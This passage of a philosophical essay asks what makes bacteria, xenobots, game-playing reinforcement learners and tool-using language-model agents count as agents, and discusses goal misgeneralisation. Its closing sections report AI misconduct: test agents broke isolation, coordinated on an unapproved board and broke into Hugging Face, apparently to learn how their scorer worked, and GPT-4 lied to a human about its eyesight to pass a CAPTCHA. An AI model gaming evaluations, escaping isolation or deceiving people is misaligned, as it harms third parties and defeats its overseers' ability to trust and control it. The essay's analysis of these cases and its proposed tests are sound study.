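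Levin has better evidence from ordinary frogs. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin reported on tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and nostrils were in the wrong places. These organs normally move in a set way as a tadpole turns into a frog, and the same movements from the wrong starting places would have produced a badly arranged frog. Many of the organs took unusual routes and ended up roughly where they belonged, so the tissue did more than repeat a fixed series of movements. Whether it has a goal in any richer sense than a thermostat does is still open.

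Xenobots also provide an answer to the objection that an artificial origin rules out agency. If it did, a xenobot assembled by hand couldn't be an agent even if it behaved exactly like a small animal that had hatched from an egg. This would be strange, because the two might be made of the same cells in the same arrangement.

### The five questions

| | Bacterium | Maze droplet | Xenobot |
|---|---|---|---|
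| *Would it behave differently if its acts had different effects?* | Yes, if its receptors detect the effects | No | Not when it walks or makes piles |
| *Is anything good or bad for it?* | Yes | No | Yes, at least for its cells |
| *Where do its goals come from?* | Evolution | It has none | Evolution and its designers |
| *Can it find new means?* | Hardly | No | Perhaps, in repairing itself |
| *Can it revise its ends?* | No | No | No |

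A bacterium that swims into a weaker solution of food soon tumbles and tries another direction. But if an experimenter replaces the food with a useless chemical that binds to the same receptors, the bacterium keeps swimming towards the chemical. The thermostat likewise carried on as before when the electrician reversed the wiring. Later generations of bacteria may do better, because those that swim towards the chemical will leave fewer descendants.

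The droplet that went astray got back on course by following the slope at each point, like a ball that bounces off a stone and continues downhill. It did not have to notice a mistake to do this, and only the experimenters had a reason to want it to reach the exit.

It's harder to say whether things are good or bad for a xenobot or only for its cells. The cells maintain themselves and can die. But the xenobot also heals as a whole, which suggests that a cut is bad for it and not only for the cells along the edge. Its goals are also hard to attribute. The designers chose its shape to make it travel far, but nothing suggests that the xenobot has that aim. Its tendency to close a wound came with the frog cells.

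When *E. coli* runs out of glucose, it can switch to lactose, another sugar, by making the enzymes needed to digest it. The bacterium inherited this response, along with a limited number of others, rather than working it out for itself. Many machines can already find new solutions, including some that learn to win games in ways their programmers had never thought of.

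## The program that learns to play a game: goals given from outside

A bacterium that stops finding food dies, but nothing comparable happens to a chess program that keeps losing. Dennett still thought someone playing against the program should take the intentional stance and assume the program wants to win. As Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains, he asked only whether this assumption predicts the program's moves, not what the program "really" wants.

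In "A Cure for the Common Code?" (1978), Dennett reported that the designer of one chess program said a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent can chase an early queen around the board with less valuable pieces. But no line of the rival program contained anything like this rule. Dennett used the case against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that believing something means having a sentence of an inner language stored in one's head.

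Such a tendency could arise if the program scores positions partly by counting the squares its pieces attack. A queen in the open attacks more squares than one on its starting square, so the program brings it out, although the programmer never thought about queens. The remark would then be true of how the program plays, even though the code contains no matching rule. So a program can have a goal that nobody wrote into it, at least in the sense that we can predict its moves from the goal.

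The example doesn't show that this description is the best one. If leaving home would reduce the number of squares the queen attacks, this program will keep the queen at home, and anyone relying on the designer's remark will predict the wrong move. Predictive success is also a weak test because people see goals so readily. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, cites a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which viewers attributed agency to moving geometric figures. Wong thinks we would withdraw such a judgement if we found nothing inside the thing to support it, so we have to look at how it works as well as what it does.

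In an old-fashioned chess program, people write both the search through possible moves and the scoring rule. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* points out that the designers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had done much of its analysis for it, but that Kasparov also drew on the work of countless other players. That is fair, but Kasparov had also learned from his own defeats, whereas a program with fixed rules would play the same way after losing a thousand games.

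### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, a program gets better at something by trial and error. In *Reinforcement learning*, Haas compares the program's problem to that of a baby plover, which has to learn to survive by hopping around its environment.

At each step, the program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and a description of the new state. In a video game, the state might be the picture on the screen, the actions the movements of the joystick, and the reward the change in the score. The program has to find a policy that brings in as much reward as possible over the whole game, which may mean giving up some reward now to get more later.

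In a common method called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for every action *a* in every state *s*. This is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and then plays as well as it can. After each step, it corrects the estimate for the action it has just taken:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*R* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *R* is the reward the program has just received, *s*′ is the new state, and max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action available in that state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones. The part in brackets is the difference between the new estimate of the step's value and the old one, and the learning rate α determines how much of this difference the program corrects.

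Suppose a corridor has four squares, A, B, C and D. The program starts each round on B. Square A has a crumb worth 2 points and D has a piece of cheese worth 10, and reaching either one ends the round. A one-way door stops the program from going back from C to B. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let all the estimates start at zero. The program usually takes the action with the higher estimate, but now and then it tries the other one.

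In the first round, the program happens to go right twice. The step from B to C brings no points, and C has no value yet, so the estimate for that step stays at zero. The step from C to D brings 10 points, so its estimate rises to 0.5 × 10, or 5. In the second round, the program goes left and gets the crumb, and the estimate for going left rises to 1. Left now looks better than right, but in the third round the program tries right again. C now has a value of 5, so the estimate for going right from B rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5, or 2.25, although this step has never brought any points itself.

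| Round | Route | Left from B | Right from B | Right from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, C, D | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | B, A | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | B, C, D | 1 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 4 | B, C, D | 1 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| After many rounds | | 2 | 9 | 10 |

From the fourth round on, the program walks away from the crumb unless it is trying out a different move. It does this because credit for the cheese has passed back from the step that reached it to the earlier step that made that possible.

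Now suppose that somebody takes the cheese away after many rounds. The program keeps going right and finds nothing. After five of these trips, its estimate for going right from B has fallen from 9 to about 1.7, which is less than the 2 points for going left, so on the sixth round it goes left for the crumb. The program's choices depend on the results of its earlier actions. The thermostat with the reversed wiring never adjusted in this way, because the results of its switching could not change its rule.

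### The case for minimal agency

Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that a program can learn from its results without being an agent. He compares two programs, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, with the correct answer supplied after each attempt. DQN learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. In both programs, an internal state came to control the output partly because of what it indicated, so both meet Dretske's conditions for agency. But AlexNet's answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture it gets next, whereas DQN's moves affect what it will face next. DQN therefore has to learn which moves lead to situations where it can score, as the corridor program did when it learned to step onto C.

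Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and he thinks a thing is an agent in the minimal sense if it learned its behaviour in this way. He also uses this history to explain what having a goal means. A heart has a function, since hearts exist because they pump blood, but no goal. A reinforcement learner has a goal because we can explain its actions by how they contribute to reward over a whole series of exchanges with its environment.

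On this account, two programs could play identically and only one be an agent. Suppose engineers train a second program to copy the one in the corridor by telling it the correct move for each square. It will also walk past the crumb, but Butlin would not count it as an agent, because its training did not depend on where its moves led. He does count a program that has stopped learning, as long as it learned in the right way. Kenton and colleagues' test would exclude that program if it were considered apart from its training, just as it would exclude a thermostat that could no longer change the rule it had learned.

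Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* gives each system a profile instead of a single verdict, rating it for goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without help), planning, and intentionality (acting for reasons). A chess engine has goals in Dennett's undemanding sense. A program that learns to play a game also has some autonomy, because it keeps making moves without prompting and relies on what it has learned. It plans minimally, because it has learned that some moves are useful for later ones. Its efficacy is low, since it affects only a virtual world.

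Dung separates goal-directed control from habit, and the corridor program has only habits. It stores a number for going right, but no information that going right leads to cheese. A "model-based" program stores separately where each action leads and how much each place is worth. If it finds D empty once and revises D's worth to match, it can calculate that the crumb is now the better choice, without four more trips to D.

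Psychologists test animals for the same difference. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported that they had trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets and then, away from the lever, made them ill after they ate the pellets. When the rats returned to the lever, they pressed less, even though pressing had never been followed by illness. A program like the one in the corridor would have pressed less only after pressing the lever and getting a bad result. In later experiments, rats trained for much longer kept pressing, so the same animal can have both kinds of control.

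Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, goes a step further and argues that programs that use a model to search ahead can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control. For him, a thing can act on reasons if it has beliefs that combine flexibly and can reflect on its reasons and approve or reject them. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, sets a strict condition even for agency. We must be able to reasonably explain a thing's behaviour by reasons it gives for it, so he concludes that a mosquito doesn't act when it bites. By contrast, *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires only that an agent can model what would happen if it acted in various ways, which a model-based program can do and the corridor program can't.

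Dung's reply is correct if a reason has to be something one can reflect on. But the rats stopped pressing because the pellets would make them ill, and it seems natural to call this their reason, though few people would suppose that the rats examined and approved it. There could be a kind of reason that guides behaviour without reflection, and model-based programs may have it too.

### AlphaGo and new kinds of problem

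In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had learned to predict the moves in a large collection of human games and had then played against itself, with a reward for winning. During a game it also searched ahead, and Dung takes this as enough to show that it could plan. On move 37 of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo put a stone where hardly any expert would have. Its own network put the chance of a human player choosing that move at about one in 10,000.

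Landgrebe and Smith object that a program like this can't deal with a new kind of problem, however good its moves are. This is true of AlphaGo. Its networks accept only a 19 by 19 board, whereas someone who learns Go on a small practice board can play on a full-sized one the same afternoon. Go programs can also fail on a familiar board. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Their program won more than 97% of its games, mostly with a strategy that people could also learn, which was to surround a ring-shaped group of stones while KataGo failed to detect the threat.

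Later programs are less specialised. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari games without being given the rules, but it had to train on each game separately. This gives Landgrebe and Smith a good reason to deny that these programs have general intelligence, but not to deny that they act. A spider acts when it builds a web, even if it can build only one kind.

### Goals that come from outside

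Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, points out in *Human Compatible* (2019) that machines, unlike humans, have no objectives of their own, so people have to supply them. He mainly worries that people will supply the wrong ones, but the same point can be used to argue against machine agency. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (2025) that current AI systems lack even basic agency, partly because they work within the rigid boundaries of programmed objectives. They contrast these systems with a bacterium, which keeps adjusting to its surroundings to survive.

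The bacterium is a strange choice for this contrast, since *E. coli* keeps swimming towards a useless chemical that fits its receptors, while the corridor program stops pursuing the missing cheese. No animal chose its basic drives either; a rat didn't decide to like sugar or to dislike being ill.

Sripada makes the parallel explicit in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*. A reinforcement learner needs a reward function, which fixes how much reward each outcome brings. Either a designer or biology has to specify that function in advance. If it ranks cheese above grapes, the learner can pick grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but not knowingly and competently. Learning won't change the ranking, because the ranking is the standard by which the learner learns. If engineers add a higher-order reward function for choosing among reward functions, they have to specify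 that one in advance too.

Sripada thinks humans may well be reinforcement learners too. He concludes that no such learner is truly morally responsible for what it does, but he still calls them agents. He seems right to separate agency from moral responsibility, because if having goals from an outside source ruled out agency, rats would not be agents, and quite possibly humans would not be either.

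Shepherds bred collies to herd sheep because that suited the shepherds, but the dog itself wants to herd. A collie that rounds up the children at a picnic isn't carrying out anybody's plan. So a program's goals aren't necessarily its designer's, even though a designer has purposes and evolution doesn't.

A better reason for thinking that the rat and the program differ is that the rat's drives help keep it alive, while the score doesn't affect whether the program keeps running. This matters for whether anything is good or bad for the program, but not for where its goals came from. Another reason is that animals can acquire quite specific new goals from general drives. Sripada gives the example of someone who enjoys athletic displays and time with their father and friends, and so becomes attached to the football team the Detroit Lions, an attachment that biology didn't specify. A program whose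 reward is the score has much less from which to develop new goals.

The objection also assumes that the program's goal is the reward its designers chose. One of the dogmas described in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) is that we can think of all goals as maximising a reward signal. Even a program that learns from such a signal may end up pursuing something else.

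### The coin at the end of the level

Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, jumps over obstacles, avoids monsters and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The program practised on 100,000 levels and became good at the game. They then tested the program on levels with the coin in a random place.

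The program still jumped over the obstacles and avoided the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes picking up the coin by accident on the way. Its skills had carried over to the new levels, since a program that was simply confused would be expected to fall into pits, but it used them to pursue the wrong goal. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The problem became much less common when they placed the coin randomly in as few as 2% of the training levels.

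In the original training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always happened together, so both goals would have earned the same reward. We therefore can't tell from those levels alone which goal the program learned. Checking a thermostat before the rewiring has the same limitation.

The program may have had no goal and only learned to run right. That explanation is less plausible for a similar program that Langosco and colleagues tested in a second experiment. This program controlled a mouse in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the mouse often went to the corner anyway. Every maze was different, so the mouse sometimes had to go left or down to get there, and a habit of only moving up and right would have left it stuck against a wall.

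Later work suggests that even "its goal is the corner" is too simple. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues examined a network trained on these mazes. They found eleven parts of it that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in those parts. They concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the context. So something inside this program supported talk of goals, as Wong requires, but it was less orderly than the program's behaviour suggested.

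A program can keep pursuing the wrong goal even when it is penalised for doing so. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Rohin Shah and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order. It learned to do this by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner too and received repeated penalties.

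### Whether the goal is the program's own

The designers wanted the CoinRun program to get the coin, and they rewarded it only for that. Nobody gave it the goal of reaching the end of the level. Russell's point therefore doesn't apply in a simple way, because people chose the reward and the training levels but not the goal that resulted.

A program's goal doesn't become its own just because it differs from the one its designers intended. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 programs in a simplified maze, following up an experiment in which a program learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They found that which of two such objects a program went for could change when they repeated the training and changed only the random numbers it started from.

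But an accidental origin can't disqualify the goal, since people often acquire lifelong interests by accident. The misprint also doesn't guide any behavior, whereas the goal of reaching the end explains why the CoinRun program jumps this pit and waits for that monster. If explaining these moves requires a goal that neither the designers nor the users have, we can only ascribe that goal to the program.

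On Butlin's account, the program's goal still seems to be reward, because it learned to run to the end by being rewarded for doing so, and it fails by its own standard when it runs past the coin. Dennett would more naturally say that it wanted to reach the end and succeeded. People who like artificial sweeteners are a similar case. Evolution gave us a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supply energy, but someone who enjoys a diet drink hasn't failed to get what she wanted. Likewise, reward explains how the program came to have its goal, but that goal seems better described as reaching the end of the level.

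So the goal is the program's own in the sense that it belongs to nobody else and guides what the program does. But the program hasn't thought about the goal and decided to keep it, as a person can, and nothing suggests that reaching the goal matters to the program.

### The five questions

*Would it behave differently if its acts had different effects?* It would while it is learning, and this is the clearest advance on the thermostat. The corridor program needed five trips to react to the missing cheese, and a model-based program might need only one. If engineers switch the learning off, a program without a model will carry on as before, although it will still respond to each new position in a game.

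Probably nothing is good or bad for the program. If a programmer multiplied all the points in the corridor by a thousand, the program would learn to take the same route, and it would be no better off than the thermostats in the warehouse.

The program's goals come from the reward its designers chose and the situations it trained in. The CoinRun program shows that these can produce a goal no one intended.

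The program can find new means far better than a bacterium can. In the game Breakout, the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one side and send the ball behind the wall, where it bounced and destroyed many bricks. Nobody had programmed this strategy. But the program could look for means only among the moves of the game, and training on another game erased what it had learned.

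The program can't revise its goals by reflecting on them. More training may replace one goal with another, as it would if the CoinRun program practised on levels with the coin in different places. But that would happen because the researchers wanted the program to get the coin and changed its training, not because the program had decided, on reflection, that the end of the level wasn't worth reaching.

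## The language model with tools: long tasks, planned means and unrequested acts

A language model with access to a computer has far more options than a game-playing program, since it can attempt almost anything a person can do by typing. In July 2026, hundreds of such systems that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. They clearly did more than a ship's navigation system does when it gives the wrong position, but it is much less clear whether they wanted anything.

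### Model, assistant and agent

A bare language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. A simple program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. In an example from *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), ChatGPT continues "Elephants don't play" with "chess". During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next in a piece of human writing, then adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make that token slightly more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing texts. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are common in human writing.

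A chat assistant is a language model trained further to answer questions, partly using people's ratings of its answers. But it still produces only text, so it affects the world only if somebody reads the text and acts on it.

A language-model agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Some of the text it produces is commands, which another program carries out, returning the results to the model as text. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton give the example of buying a cinema ticket. The user asks only for a ticket for this evening. The agent looks up what is showing, reads reviews, considers what the user has liked before and buys the ticket, although nobody listed these steps for it.

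| | Bare model | Chat assistant | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What does it produce?* | A continuation | An answer | Commands, and a report at the end |
| *What does its output change directly?* | Nothing | What the user reads | Files, websites and other programs |
| *What can it refer back to?* | The text it was given | The conversation | The record of its work, and any notes it has saved |
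| *Who usually notices a mistake?* | Nobody | The user | Often the agent, from the results |

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a shopkeeper has two September sales reports with different totals. She asks an agent to find out why and correct the wrong one. A turn of the loop might go like this.

1. The harness, which runs the loop, puts together a text. It contains the shopkeeper's request, a list of the available tools and a transcript of everything that has happened so far.
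2. The model continues this text. It writes that one report may have left out refunds, and then a command to open the list of refunds.
3. The harness carries out the command.
4. There is no file with that name, so the harness adds an error message to the transcript.
5. The next turn begins with the longer text, and this time the model writes a command to search for files with similar names.

The loop stops when the model writes a final report instead of a command, or when it reaches a limit on time or cost.

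The transcript serves as the agent's memory, because the model's parameters stay the same throughout the task. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. In a long task the transcript may become too long for the model to take in, so the model also writes summaries of its progress. If a summary is wrong, the agent will keep relying on it, as Shelby would rely on a misleading photograph.

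The agent's commands change its environment, and these changes determine what it encounters next. If the agent deletes a file in the third turn, it won't find the file in the tenth.

The agent can correct itself using the results its tools return. If a file is missing, it looks somewhere else, whereas a thermostat with reversed wiring keeps sending the same signal. The agent can do this partly because the model has learned from what people write, and people usually do the same when they can't find a file. Many recent models have also had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens whatever steps led to a correct result.

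This extra training matters on Butlin's account of minimal agency, which requires a thing to have learned its behaviour from the results of its actions. A model that has only learned to predict the next word resembles AlexNet, the program that sorted pictures, because its guess about one word doesn't affect which text it sees next. A model that has practised using tools over many steps resembles DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games. So Butlin could count only the model trained with tools as an agent, even if both models had the same number of parameters and ran in the same loop.

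### How long a task it can finish

People chatting with a model can ignore a wrong answer or ask again, but when an agent works alone, its mistakes can accumulate. Barandiaran and Almendros imagine an agent that is 98% accurate at baking a cake and still ends up putting a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If every step has a 98% chance of going right and nobody corrects any errors, an agent has an even chance of getting through 34 steps and about a one in 24,000 chance of getting through 500.

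METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how far agents get in practice. Its researchers find out how long skilled people take over a range of tasks, most of them in software, and then have an agent attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, and *k* determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. Suppose that *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 0.9. The agent would then complete about 87% of the tasks that take a person an hour and a half. For an 80% chance of success, it would need tasks of about two and a half hours.

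In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR reported a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025), which is about six doublings in 29 months. It put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut undoes only about a third of one doubling, so the trend still holds.

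METR's highest published result in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) was "at least 16 hours", for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. When an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the estimate of the task length at which it would succeed half the time depends heavily on a few results at the top of the range.

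A 12-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours. The agent itself may finish much sooner. Most of these tasks come with clear instructions and a definite way to check the result, so the horizons are weak evidence of how well an agent would run a school.

Still, long tasks are good evidence that agents find and correct mistakes. To complete half of all 500-step tasks without correcting any errors, an agent would have to make a mistake less than once in 700 steps. Agents make mistakes much more often than that, and their transcripts are full of failed commands followed by different ones. The closed bridge was meant to test this kind of ability, which may or may not amount to understanding.

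### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, thinks an agent doesn't have to be intelligent. In "AI as Agency Without Intelligence" (2023), he argued that engineers have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to understand anything. According to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a Moritz College of Law notice for one of his lectures, he would rather ask what kind of agents AI systems are than whether they really think. In a 2025 paper he defended the more general claim that agency is multiply realisable, meaning that human intelligence is one way to be an agent and artificial intelligence is another.

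He relies on three criteria from "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), which he wrote with J. W. Sanders.

- *Interactivity.* The thing and its surroundings act on each other.
- *Autonomy.* It can change its own state without something outside causing each change directly.
- *Adaptability.* Its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

These criteria concern only states, changes and rules, so a thing can meet them without knowing what its states mean. Floridi and Sanders discuss a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie made out of matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and contains coloured beads, which stand for moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose a move, adds beads of the winning colours after a win, and removes beads after a loss, so the machine gets better over many games. Floridi and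 Sanders count it as an agent at the level of detail available to somebody who watches a whole tournament without knowing how the beads work, because that person sees a player that interacts, makes its own choices and adapts. It isn't an agent at the level of detail that includes the procedure for changing the beads, because there it is following a fixed rule.

A language-model agent can also be described in two ways. The shopkeeper would say it adapts, since it stops looking for the missing file and tries something else. An engineer who knows that the parameters never change would say it applies one fixed rule to a growing transcript. But the engineer's description doesn't make the shopkeeper's false. People adapt, even though a physicist could perhaps describe them as following fixed laws applied to a changing brain.

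Wong complains that Floridi and many others simply assume that artificial systems can act. This matters for the matchboxes because, if the three criteria define agency, a pile of matchboxes can be an agent, and anyone who finds this absurd will reject the definition. The criteria identify a real difference between the matchboxes and a stone, but they don't establish whether it is the difference between acting and not acting.

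The philosopher Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), thinks Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. She quotes Floridi and Sanders' remark that, in one sense of "agent", "there is no difference between Jan and an earthquake", because a man called Jan and an earthquake both affect their surroundings. She asks why we shouldn't call both of them causes instead. That is a good question about the broad sense, but the three criteria are narrower, and an earthquake doesn't meet them because it doesn't learn from earlier earthquakes.

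Her other objection is a stronger challenge to the claim that agency has separated from intelligence. ChatGPT writes nothing until someone gives it a prompt, and little of what it writes is good unless that person chooses the prompt well, checks the answer and asks for changes. So the text is the work of a "collaborative agent" made up of a model and a person who understands what they are doing. Van Lier argues that as long as a human supervises, the agent as a whole isn't without intelligence.

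This fairly described how people used chatbots in 2023. It fits the shopkeeper less well, since she writes two sentences and goes to serve a customer. She understands what she wants, but the agent finds out why the totals differ. If making the request makes her part of what corrected the report, then giving an address makes a passenger part of what drives the taxi.

Van Lier prefers to describe an agent as something that things can be "up to", an idea she takes from the philosopher Helen Steward. Steward points out that an animal has to eat but can still settle when to eat and which way to go to the food. Van Lier adds that an agent's behaviour follows stable patterns but can always depart from them. She leaves open whether language models qualify, and asks whether one can choose not to respond. A chat assistant can refuse a request, but the refusal is itself a response. A language-model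 agent has slightly more options, because it can end its work early or wait for another program to finish. The shopkeeper has also left the agent to settle where to look first. Two copies given the same request might well take different routes, since the harness picks tokens partly at random. Randomness alone wouldn't be evidence of agency, since a roulette wheel is random too, but both copies would be looking for the missing refunds.

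### Intelligence without agency

Barandiaran and Almendros reverse Floridi's formula and describe language models as collective intelligence without agency. They call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Its knowledge comes from what millions of people have written, and users who talk to it help create the impression that somebody is there.

To decide whether a language model is an agent, they apply the three conditions that Barandiaran and his colleagues had used for the bacterium: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. They find that a model doesn't produce or maintain itself. It is even hard to say what would count as the individual, because the parameters, the text and the computer are all candidates, and the computer would run any other program just as well. The model also has no norms of its own, since people choose the error that its training reduces and nothing threatens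 the model if it answers badly. Nor does it start anything, because each answer follows passively from the prompt. They concede that memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other models partly change this last point, since an agent with these additions can alter the conditions that shape what it does next.

By 2026, the concession has become more important. An agent that installs a program, saves notes and tells another agent what to do changes the conditions it will work under for the next hour. Their supporting claim that language models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them to is also out of date. In the loop, an error message is often enough, and models trained with reinforcement learning frequently stop partway through their reasoning and start again.

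Barandiaran and Almendros's other two reasons still hold, because a model that gets better at long tasks still doesn't produce itself. The shopkeeper's agent can notice that it opened the wrong file, but nothing bad happens to it if it doesn't. Judging by the bacterium, though, self-production seems to explain why things can be good or bad for something better than it explains why something has goals. If so, Barandiaran and Almendros have a strong case that nothing matters to a language-model agent, but a weaker one that it never acts. They grant that if an "autonomous agent" is just an automatic system that performs a series of tasks well, models with the right additions may already qualify.

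Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a May 2026 symposium where philosophers and computer scientists discussed these questions and Barandiaran defended his conditions. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi also denied that language models are agents, but for a different reason. In her view, they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce statistical patterns in language, so their resemblance to agents is no evidence that they are agents.

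Barandiaran and Almendros don't accept the statistical part of this reason. They point out that a brain, at the level of its neurons, could also be described as a collection of dumb random processes, and that what matters is how the processes fit together. They seem right. "It only predicts the next word" describes how the shopkeeper's agent produces each command, but she can't tell from that whether the agent will look for the refunds. Hattiangadi's denial that language models have beliefs is harder to assess, because it depends on what beliefs are. If she is right, a language-model agent can't act intentionally, but neither can Burge's paramecium, and he thinks it acts.

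Others at the symposium treated agency as a matter of degree. The computer scientist Tegan Maharaj suggested looking at goal-directedness, long-term planning, direct effects on the world and flexibility. Chai and Railton list seven capacities: representing things, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning, and doing all of this without outside control. They see little reason to deny that a sponge larva looking for a place to settle is a very limited agent. A language-model agent has more of most of these capacities than the larva. Learning may be the exception, because the agent usually loses what it learned in one task by the next unless somebody arranges for it to keep notes.

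### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had been attacked. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI published *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August, and on 26 August METR published the results of its own short investigation into how the agents had behaved and reasoned.

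The roughly 1,200 agents in the test were supposed to work in isolation, but METR found that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The attack is hard to fit into van Lier's picture of a person and a model acting together under the person's supervision. People at OpenAI had started the test, but they didn't identify the agents' part in the attack until a week after it was over. No intelligent supervisor was overseeing the attack, so if an act requires one, the attack was not an act.

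It is also hard to say how many agents there were. If all 1,200 ran on the same model, there was one agent if we identify an agent with its parameters, and 1,200 if we identify it with its transcript. The second answer is more useful here, since about 500 didn't join the attack, and the parameters alone can't explain the difference. But the message board put parts of each transcript into many others, so the transcripts weren't clearly separate. Barandiaran and Almendros could reasonably call this a lack of individuality. Chai and Railton expect such cases to make it hard to identify which agent is responsible for something.

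### Whose end it was

The agents may have had ends of their own, since they learned about the scorer, contacted each other and entered another company's computers without being told to. Or they may have been pursuing the end they were given, by means nobody had foreseen. A student who wants to do well in an exam has a reason to find out how the examiner gives marks, and might break into the examiner's office for that reason alone.

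Chai and Railton would expect something like the second reading. They say that people still set the end goals of most AI systems, but that the systems are free to form plans and sub-goals. This freedom makes them useful, because a driverless taxi would be no help to a passenger who had to specify every turn. But it also lets them form sub-goals that nobody wants. An agent may protect itself from interference, deceive the people who monitor it or secretly acquire resources, because each can help it achieve almost any goal.

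A well-known earlier case has the same structure. During tests before its release in 2023, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out machines. The worker it contacted asked whether it was a robot, and it replied that it had poor eyesight. Nobody had told it to say this, but the lie served the task. At the symposium, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre used the case to argue that sophisticated behaviour doesn't settle whether something is an agent. In his view, an agent pursues its own ends, and AI systems still get theirs from outside.

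If METR is right about the agents' motives, the second reading explains the break-in better. But "the end they had been given" is ambiguous. OpenAI wanted to know how good the agents were at certain tasks, and a high score they got by studying the scorer was no use for that. In training, solving a task and passing the check on the solution nearly always go together, as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun. A model may therefore learn to aim at passing the check. The agents would then have an end that nobody else had, and they would have got it from training, without deliberating.

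Observers can't tell from the break-in alone which of these accounts is true. As with the thermostat, they need situations in which the different ends would lead to different behaviour.

Researchers could first tell the agents exactly how the scorer works. Agents that wanted this information to get a good result would then have no reason to look for it, whereas agents that liked getting into forbidden places would keep looking. Researchers could also give the scorer a known fault, so that a wrong answer gets full marks. An agent trying to do the task will still give the right answer, and perhaps mention the fault, while an agent trying to get a high score will give the wrong answer.

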